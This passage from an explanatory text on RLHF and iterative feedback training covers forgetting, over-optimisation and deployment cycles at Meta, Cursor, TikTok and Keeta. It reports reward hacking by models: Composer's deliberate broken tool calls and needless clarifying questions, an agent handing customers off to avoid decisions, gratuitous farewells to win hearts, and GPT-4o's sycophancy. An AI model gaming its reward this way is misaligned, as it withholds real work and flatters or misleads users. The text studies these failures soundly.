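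A more direct test is to let the base model try a problem many times. If any attempt is correct, reinforcement learning may only have made that answer more frequent. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models matched or beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning when $k$ was large. They also cite another 2025 study, which found instead that reinforcement learning combined existing skills into new ones.

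Shen and colleagues used chess because a program can list every legal move and check whether the chosen one is right. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play and then trained them on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct, and 0 otherwise. The researchers could then see how the probability of each move had changed.

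If reinforcement learning only sharpened existing preferences, the new probability of each move would be roughly the old one raised to some power above 1, then rescaled so that the total is 100%. With a power of 2, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. The order of the moves would stay the same whatever the power. This formula fitted the trained models only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% into the top three and strengthened some wrong moves that the model already favoured.

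The moves that the earlier model played less than 5% of the time are the best evidence that training produced something new, but 5% is a generous threshold. A model that plays a move 4% of the time has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts, so some of these "nearly absent" moves were well within the earlier model's reach. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while success on a single attempt rose. This fits the elicitation view better than the idea that training made many new solutions available.

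What the model learned in pretraining also limited how well it performed after later training. Across Shen and colleagues' chess models, a lower pretraining loss predicted better results after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. A language model with a billion weights showed the same pattern in maths. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss also helped later reinforcement learning in Cursor's coding model.

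This evidence doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. Epoch AI, in an article on the cost of running models, argues that more reinforcement learning has made possible some tasks that earlier models could not do however long they computed. The difference between creating an ability and bringing out an existing one is also partly a matter of degree. A policy that produces a solution once in a billion attempts can technically solve the problem, but too rarely to be useful. Long training on tasks with checked answers can reach such solutions through many smaller improvements, each making the next easier to find.

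These experiments all used automatic checks. When the feedback is human preferences, critics go further and call RLHF "just style". Lambert replies in an appendix to his book that style is a large part of what people value in a text. He points out that Llama 3's chat models did very well on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, which people generally credit to the models' concise and lively manner. He adds that good RLHF also raises scores on common benchmarks.

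Lambert's comparison of two versions of Tülu 3 shows how much preference training can change an answer without adding new knowledge. When asked what RLHF is, the version with only supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs. After preference training, the model gave similar information in a longer answer with numbered points and headings. A reader may find the second answer easier to use or merely longer. Lambert also concedes that training too hard for chat scores can make a model worse at maths and programming. The developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models reported that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark results.

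Human labels carry little information. A few hundred thousand comparisons can't hold the contents of a medical textbook, so a model's medical knowledge has to come from another source, such as pretraining. But comparisons can train the model to mention a drug's risks before its benefits, or to admit when it isn't sure, which can matter more to a patient than another fact.

### Forgetting

Feedback training can also make a model worse at things it could do before. After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI called this an alignment tax, because developers might avoid a method that makes models safer if it also makes them less capable.

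OpenAI's remedy was to keep some pretraining going. During reinforcement learning, it also trained the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text, by adding one term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the old text. This reduced the losses on all the tests, and on one test of everyday reasoning the model even overtook GPT-3. Raters liked the answers about as much as before. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

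A stronger KL penalty worked less well, lowering the reward considerably without fully restoring scores on two of the reading tests. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers the policy writes in training. If customers' prompts rarely call for translation, the penalty does little to preserve the model's ability to translate, whereas pretraining text covers far more subjects.

More recent work uses the same idea in other phases. Song and colleagues mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning and found this can preserve broader abilities. In a controlled test with a model of 124 million weights, they also added practice solutions at the end of pretraining and throughout reinforcement learning. The model trained this way solved more puzzles than one trained in separate phases with the same total computation. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on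 Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with an intermediate phase of harder problems, in which a fifth of the training budget went to problems from the earlier range to prevent forgetting.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared models that had learned a new task equally well by each method, and found that those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far its answers to the new task had moved from the original model's. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, while demonstrations written by someone else can move it much further.

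In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues examined ten models and found that reinforcement learning and DPO had effectively changed only 5–30% of the weights. Rounding may explain part of this result, because computers store weights with limited precision and very small updates can disappear. A small change can still be harmful. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama only on chat prompts, its maths score fell by 12 points.

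### Lost diversity

A model can keep all its knowledge and still become more repetitive. Suppose a model tells the story of the moon landing in five ways, each with a probability of 20%. Children like them equally, but the reward model happens to score one of them 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy multiplies that version's probability by $e^{0.2/0.05} \approx 55$ relative to the others and tells it 93% of the time. Pretraining would have preserved the variety, because a model that always told one version would have a high loss on texts that told the other four.

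Kirk and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but wrote noticeably less varied answers. Less variety may be what a developer wants for a factual question, but it is a disadvantage for a novelist looking for ideas. It also makes later training harder, because a model learns little from comparisons between nearly identical answers.

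The flat pass@16 (the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts) in Shen and colleagues' chess models is probably a related effect. Training made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but later attempts added fewer different ideas. In Song and colleagues' controlled test, mixing the phases improved both pass@16 and the success rate on a single attempt.

### Feedback inside the pretraining text

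Pretraining data can also contain users' reactions to chatbots. Millions of chatbot conversations are now public, in collections such as WildChat or on web pages where people have posted them, and a developer who gathers text from the internet may include them. The model is then trained on those reactions only as more text to predict.

Suppose a log contains an explanation of the moon landing, followed by a parent's complaint that their child doesn't know what an orbit is. Ordinary pretraining makes the model more likely to produce the flawed explanation, since it is part of the text, and more likely to produce the complaint after such an explanation. The model may learn a lot about what annoys parents, but the loss doesn't penalize it for annoying them. To use the complaint as feedback, the developer has to drop the bad explanation from the training data, train on a corrected one, or turn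 the complaint into a reward.

Korbak and colleagues used another method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored the pretraining text automatically and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment according to its score. The model learned to predict all the text with the usual loss, but also learned which kind of text follows each marker. To get good text from the finished model, a user starts the prompt with the "good" marker.

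This method, called conditional training, worked best overall of the five methods tested. It reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and largely kept the model's other abilities. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback, which suggests that preventing bad habits is easier than removing them. However, the models were small, and the scores came from automatic tools that looked for toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. Such tools can score billions of tokens, but they capture only simple preferences. Judging whether an explanation suits a six-year-old would require a reward model trained on people's choices, whose mistakes would affect all of pretraining.

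A later project, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025), combined markers for harmful text with filtering, rewritten versions of dangerous material and examples of refusals. Harmful requests succeeded much less often against the resulting model. These methods set the preferences before the model writes any answers, so people still have to judge its answers to correct faults that appear only in use.

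## Repeating the cycle with a deployed model

After a round of training, the model writes answers that nobody has judged. Suppose raters taught a model to explain the moon landing instead of listing more requests, mostly by comparing explanations with lists. The new model always explains, so it is now more useful to compare two explanations, one of which may contain an invented quotation from an astronaut. The old judgements are still right, but most of them do not help the reward model choose between explanations.

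Developers therefore ask people to judge the new model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the cycle. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives Llama 2 as an early example, for which Meta collected comparisons in 14 stages. Early versions of Claude also went through several rounds. Lambert adds that little published work documents why fresh judgements are necessary. Some of the best evidence comes from products whose developers have repeated the cycle many times.

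### One cycle at Meta

Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024. It released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025, 19 to 41 days apart.

Each cycle begins when Meta deploys a version of the model. Meta logs users' conversations with it, while raters, user researchers and content specialists chat with the same version through an internal page. Meta filters and samples the conversations. Raters then compare replies, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite bad replies. Finally, Meta retrains its reward models.

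The next step is to train the chat model with rejection sampling, a little DPO and then reinforcement learning. Training starts from Llama 3.1 70B rather than the previous character model, so a bad version's weights don't carry over, although its conversations still can because they are in the log.

Candidates then go through benchmarks, automatic counts of known faults, and a comparison in which the reward models score their replies against the previous version's. The last check is a seven-day A/B test in which each version gets about 10% of traffic.

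The cycle works well for faults that show up only in use. Users who wrote in Hindi often got replies in English, partly because the reward model scored English replies higher. Meta collected failures from live conversations, added them to the training data and asked raters for more comparisons to correct the reward model. Between versions 13 and 14, the share of Hindi conversations with a reply in the right language rose from 62% to 83%.

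### How quickly reward models age

Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons. Each model was trained on all batches up to its own date. The table shows how often each model picked the reply that raters preferred in finished conversations.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | **0.725** | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
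| October | 0.715 | **0.721** | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | **0.725** | 0.619 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | **0.742** |

The September model scored 0.725 on its own batch but 0.572 on the next, collected less than a month later. Its score on live chats fell from 0.608 to 0.503, no better than chance. Raters' mistakes can't explain the 0.503, because the October model scored 0.644 on the same live chats after training on the later batch.

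The word "ageing" may be slightly misleading, though. If preferences or replies drifted steadily, the September model should have done worse on the December batch than on the October one, but its accuracy hardly changed after the first drop. The drop looks more like a difference between any two batches, perhaps because each covers different models, topics or raters. Nie and colleagues also conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. They kept the rating instructions almost constant, which probably explains why new batches didn't make the models worse on old ones.

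In both cases, a reward model's accuracy on its own batch of comparisons is weak evidence of how well it will score the next version's replies, so Meta needs new comparisons to measure that.

### Recent and older prompts

Prompts also become outdated. In Meta's reinforcement learning, a prompt is the beginning of a real conversation, including replies from whichever model version was deployed at the time, and the policy writes only the next reply. When the prompt comes from an old log, the new model has to continue a conversation that it would not have had.

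To measure the effect, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth than the other. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who take part. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user takes part.

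The test doesn't show that the old replies were the cause. Recent traffic also reflects current users, topics and features, and any of these could make recent prompts more useful for training. A cleaner test would use recent conversations but replace the character's replies with an older model's.

Another experiment suggests that the replies in a prompt affect the policy's style. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so it could not reward them directly. The policy's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation history, whose style the policy tends to copy. The reward model may also have given higher scores to a chatty tone that usually comes with emojis. If the history is the cause, one version of a model can pass a habit to the next through the logs, even when training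 starts from clean weights. Meta now removes repeated phrases and broken formatting from the prompts before training.

### Version 12

Data from the eight public versions show how well reward models predicted users' behaviour. Each win rate in the table is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's. The last two columns come from A/B tests.

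| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| **12** | **70.7%** | **43.7%** | **+0.05%** | **−2.9%** |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
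| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts and was the only version to reduce engagement depth. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −5.6% to −0.2%, so the drop was probably real, but its size is uncertain. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards replies unlike those the raters had judged, where the reward model's scores were unreliable. On internal prompts, the reward model scored version 12 below its predecessor more often than above it, which should have been a warning.

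Meta then decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. A model can be rejected for a very high win rate because it can mean that the policy has moved outside the range where the reward model is reliable. A large gap between the two win rates also counts as a danger sign.

The 65% limit fits Meta's results poorly. Versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful, yet both exceeded it on user prompts. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limits, but version 14 reached 68.1%. The gap between the win rates better distinguishes version 12, the one failure, from the rest. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But with only one failure, almost any rule chosen afterwards will fit.

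### What the engagement figures measure

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improving both breadth and depth, but by their own confidence intervals, only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 clearly did so. Better feedback also doesn't explain all of these gains. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate comparison with text-only chat, as much as the version's whole gain. Version 10 let characters send images without being asked, which the researchers call that version's main source of engagement.

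Depth can also change for reasons unrelated to quality, because it counts only people who take part. Suppose 50 users send 20 messages each. If a better version attracts ten more people who send two messages each, the average falls from 20 to 17, although nobody is using the product less.

Most importantly, engagement is not the same as benefit to users. Someone who sends a character 20% more messages may be enjoying the conversation, repeating things that the character forgot, or staying up later than they meant to. All three count as success by these measures. The measures also don't reflect skills that the characters seldom need, such as coding. The score on MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14.

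### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor has shortened the cycle from weeks to hours for Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the system as of March 2026. The system extends the approach Cursor had used for its Tab suggestions, with users' reactions as the reward.

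Developers normally train coding agents in simulated projects, where a program can run the code and test it. The person who gives the instructions and changes their mind is harder to simulate than the computer. Training on real sessions avoids having to guess how that person would behave.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then runs automatic tests to catch serious losses of ability. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the training data comes from the model being updated. Jackson and colleagues say that even with this data, each update needs a large batch because user reactions are so noisy. They expect older data to make learning harder and over-optimisation more likely.

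A/B tests of Composer 1.5 found that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. If 80 of every 100 edits survived before, and the 2.28% is a relative change, about 82 would survive now. The reward depends partly on the agent's edits, so these measures are probably close to it. That makes them better evidence that training improved what it aimed at than that programmers got better software.

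### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer acts through tool calls, short commands that tell a program to read a file or run a test. To clean the data, Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

This can happen without any plan to cheat because of how the policy gradient works. Suppose genuine attempts at a hard task fail eight times in ten, with a reward of −1 for a failure and +1 for a success. Their average reward is −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken calls get no reward or penalty because they are left out of the training data. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so broken calls can gain some of the probability that genuine attempts lose. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

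A less obvious exploit involved clarifying questions. A good agent asks them when a request is ambiguous, but Composer began asking them to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. In a made-up example, a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of success, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking is better. If the user's reply doesn't raise that chance above 50%, asking again is still better, and the work never gets done. A penalty of 0.3 per question would make the edit the better choice. Jackson and colleagues say only that they noticed the share of edits falling and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

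Meta's thumbs-up models had the opposite bias, because users waited for the final answer before reacting. A system can therefore ask too many or too few questions depending on when the product records a reward, even if users want the same thing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, where a cheating model gets a higher score. Users with work to do will complain, so each exploit effectively produces a bug report. This argument holds only if the complaints affect the reward, and in both of these cases the reward had a gap. Cursor discovered the problem with the questions by monitoring the edit rate.

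### Weekly updates from clicks

A search system at TikTok has a cycle length between Meta's and Cursor's. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites a search query to fit the video the user has just watched. For example, someone who watches a clip about the moon landing and types "how did they get back" probably wants to know about the astronauts' return.

A program scores the rewritten queries without human ratings, using videos that users clicked and videos that they ignored. TikTok's existing ranking model scores how relevant each video is to the new query, and a rewrite earns a high reward if it raises the clicked videos above the ignored ones. Because the clicks are judgements of videos, the same clicks can be used to score any number of new rewrites, whereas a programmer's reaction to a Composer edit applies only to that edit.

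Every week, TikTok trains a candidate from the current model and tests both on the following week's data. The candidate replaces the current model only if it improves on three measures related to the reward and stays within set limits on four others, such as average length. In just over five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed. Three of the four failures broke one of the limits, and TikTok would have released them if it had checked only reward.

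A trial before those five months showed why the limits matter. The rewrites grew longer each week, and more of them hit the maximum length, while the reward kept rising. Wen and colleagues added a penalty for length and for being cut off, then tested it by training two candidates on the same week's data. With the penalty, the share of rewrites that hit the maximum fell from 82% to 38%. The average relevance of the clicked videos rose slightly, from 0.374 to 0.394, so the extra words had not been helping.

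Reward scores from different weeks aren't always comparable. When TikTok upgraded its ranking model in March, the gap between the candidate and current models jumped on one measure and dropped on another, then returned to normal the following week. Changing the source of the reward is likely to cause a similar break in the scores, which developers shouldn't mistake for progress.

### Learning from inspected failures

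*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, a customer-service agent for food delivery at Keeta, part of the Chinese company Meituan. The system's main signal is neither raters' comparisons nor users' reactions. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own model of 31 billion weights. It first trained that model on records of the existing service, then improved it in five rounds.

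In each round, an external language model checks the agent's conversations for evidence of failure, such as a promised refund that never appears in the order system, and judges whether the agent caused it. If a tool or a written policy caused the failure, people fix the tool or policy, because otherwise the agent might learn to work around it. If the agent caused the failure, the external model finds the first wrong decision and writes a correction.

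Training then uses two copies of the agent. The first receives the conversation up to the mistake and writes the next step. The second also receives the diagnosis and the correction, and assigns probabilities to the tokens in that step. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. This gives each token its own target, whereas a thumbs-down gives a single rating to the whole answer.

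Over the five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it. The satisfaction figures are the better evidence, because both the failure rates and the training data came from inspection by a language model. In simulated cases scored on what actually happened to the order, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

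Other ways of training on the same corrections failed. Supervised fine-tuning collapsed during training. A preference method taught the agent to pass customers straight to human staff, and the agent completed only 15.1% of simulated cases. A handover, like Composer's needless questions, lets an agent avoid a decision it might get wrong.

CARE also partly solves the problem of stale data. Delivery rules change often, so a refund that was right in March may be wrong in June. Jiang and colleagues store each failure with the rules in force at the time and show those rules to the model in training. The old example then remains correct, and the model learns to follow whichever rules it is given. This works for written policies but not for changes in users' taste, because there is no similar document to show the model.

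### Choosing the length of the cycle

The four systems differ in how often they change and in what they trust.

| System | New version | Main training signal | Check on a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's characters | Every 19–41 days | Raters' comparisons | Reward-model win rates, then a seven-day A/B test |
| CoRe | Weekly | Clicks, scored by a ranking model | Seven measures on the next week's data |
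| Composer | As often as every five hours | Programmers' reactions | Automatic tests, with monitoring in use |
| CARE | Five rounds by October 2026 | Failures that another model found and corrected | Simulation, inspection, online comparison and a person's approval |

A short cycle keeps the data close to the current model's behavior but leaves little time to check each step. With a five-hour cycle, Cursor could release about 33 newer versions of Composer during a seven-day A/B test of one version. Five hours is also too short to learn whether users come back the next day, so a fast cycle has to rely on immediate reactions.

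The small size of each step makes checking harder still. To detect a difference $\delta$ in a share $p$ reliably, an A/B test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

observations in each group. Detecting a rise from 80% to 81.8% in surviving edits would take about 8,000 edits per group. If 30 versions had each contributed an equal part of that rise, detecting one version's part would take about 7 million. Cursor can sensibly test the combined effect of many updates, but can hardly prove that each one helped.

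The choice between raters and users depends on how well users' actions indicate quality. Programmers have a reason to delete bad code, so the fact that they keep a piece of code is some evidence that it is good. A user's reply to a chat character is much weaker evidence, so Meta relies mainly on raters. Nie and colleagues say that how to use users' reactions effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question. Raters are slower, but they can follow written instructions and judge a reply that no user has seen.

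### When answers return as training text

A feedback cycle can also arise without a reward model. People post the answers they like from one model and discard the rest, and a later model trains on the resulting web pages. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) cites the example of GPT-3.5, whose web data included texts that people had written with GPT-3.

The paper proves that repeated training on selected answers is equivalent to a special case of the policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for answers that survive selection and 0 for the rest. In its experiments, a program kept only valid solutions to planning problems, and a model with 4 billion weights more than doubled its original performance within five generations. When users select the answers, the reward is hard to control because nobody has written it down. For example, an entertaining falsehood would be rewarded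 if people shared it widely.

Developers can similarly train later models on product logs. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of programmers working with agents. The model came out in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). If a developer keeps only the sessions that ended well, that selection acts as a reward, even though the training looks like ordinary prediction.

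### When an agent works for hours

Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. That delay is growing as agents take on longer tasks. In January 2026, Cursor described experiments with agents that work on their own for weeks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on these long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit.

Even clear feedback can arrive too late. If an agent works for 12 hours and Cursor releases a new version every five hours, two newer versions have replaced the model by the time the user judges the result. Waiting for that feedback slows the cycle, while training on it after the newer releases means using older data.

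Short waiting times also distort the sample. After five hours, the log contains verdicts on tasks that finished quickly or failed early, but none on a task that needs eight hours. A developer who trains on the verdicts received so far will give too much weight to short tasks and quick failures. Grouping tasks by starting time and waiting until nearly all of them have finished would avoid this, but it would make the cycle longer.

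It is also harder to tell which steps helped or hurt, because an agent that works all day may make hundreds of decisions before receiving a single verdict. Software tests along the way can give earlier feedback, and an inspector can look for the first wrong decision, as in CARE. But tests may miss what the user cares about, and the inspector may blame the wrong step.

Jackson and colleagues say they are still adapting their system to these slower responses. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports better work on long tasks, but attributes it to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. The improvement therefore doesn't show how well a model can learn from feedback that takes hours to arrive.

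## When higher ratings hide a worse model

A developer who trains a model on ratings usually also checks its ratings before release, so a fault that doesn't lower the ratings can get through both steps. Sometimes the reward model scores an answer higher than people would, and fresh human judgements can correct that. But people also give high ratings to answers that flatter or mislead them, and more ratings of the same kind only confirm the mistake.

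### Why high scores overstate quality

A reward model's score is an estimate, made up of an answer's real quality plus some error. The errors may average out over ordinary answers, but not among the highest-scoring ones, because an answer can reach the top either by being good or by being overrated. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally widely, then on average half of an answer's lead over the mean score is error, so an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point better than the mean.

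Choosing the highest-scoring answer still helps, though less than the score suggests. Quality starts to fall when training produces answers unlike any that raters have compared. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, and the reward model learned to score them higher, training will keep making answers longer even after the extra words stop helping. This is called over-optimisation, which means raising the measured reward past the point where real quality stops improving.

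Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Measuring it with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

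The proxy's score generally kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score's gain:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient from earlier sections. Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Setting the slope to zero puts its peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

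With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the best-of-$n$ formula, picking the best of 6 answers gives about three quarters of the possible gain, and picking the best of about 150 gives all of it. Picking the best of 22,000 gives only three quarters again, although the proxy's score is higher than before. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

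Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. If it holds, a penalty can keep the policy from moving too far, but the developer can't use it to find where the gold score peaks.

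The formula also suggests why repeating the cycle helps. If a developer covers the same distance in $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, the gain increases by $\beta d \log k$. At the single-round peak for reinforcement learning, the gain is $\beta d$, so four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much. This assumes the constants stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

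### Later results on over-optimisation

Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

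How far a developer can safely go depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further adds risk but can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons increase the useful divergence by at most about 2.3, which corresponds to choosing from ten times as many answers in best-of-$n$ sampling.

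In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion weights labelled M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each additional comparison helped less. This held even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

All this work uses another model to define what counts as a good answer. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

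### Meta's Love-reaction experiment

At Meta, Han and colleagues also used their classifier for Love reactions as a reward in training. Users give these reactions, which appear as hearts, to about 0.1% of messages. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. This link was stronger than the one for thumbs-up. It doesn't prove that earning more hearts brings people back, since people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and keep using it.

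The researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
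| Unsafe answers to provoking prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a million prompts produced only about 1,000 of them for the baseline, 1,100 for the middle version and 1,280 for the third. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the 9.7% increase, and 18.7% to 37.4% for the 28% increase. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

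Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. If every score were 10 points higher, the larger fall would be only 2%. Still, helpfulness clearly fell, and it fell more in the version that gave more weight to hearts.

The classifier's average prediction rose by 18% for the middle version and 33% for the third, and both figures lie within the confidence intervals for the real increases. The answers also became less helpful and sometimes absurd, even though the reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. This is a different failure from the one that Gao and colleagues measured.

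### Why farewells won

Users often give hearts at the end of a good conversation, as they do with thumbs-up clicks on Meta's characters. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The classifier correctly predicted more hearts for these messages, but users were probably reacting to the good conversation that came before. A policy writing its next answer can't improve the conversation so far, but it can raise its predicted score by saying goodbye at any point.

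The version with the highest weight said goodbye even when it made no sense, for example each time one user typed gibberish. It also responded to a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Farewells explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The share of answers with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if each of those answers still had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would raise the total by only about 2%, far less than the actual 28%. Most of the increase probably came from a warmer and more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

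Han and colleagues had guarded against a better-known exploit, longer answers, by checking that their classifier didn't strongly favour them. This worked, as average answer length changed by no more than 2%. They found the farewells by reading conversations. Measuring the share of answers with "bye" is easy, but someone has to know to look for it first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o passed several checks before release, but the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a detailed account of the problem on 2 May 2025, a week after the release.

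The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift.

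OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. The account gives no results for the update without the thumbs signal, so it does not show that the signal caused the problem, though the signal plausibly contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI had several sources of evidence about the new model, and each lacked something important.

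| Source | Information it gave | Information it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs used in training | Whether an answer pleased the user who rated it | Whether the answer was true or good for that user |
| Automatic tests | Skill at maths, coding and chat, and some aspects of personality | Sycophancy, which no release test measured |
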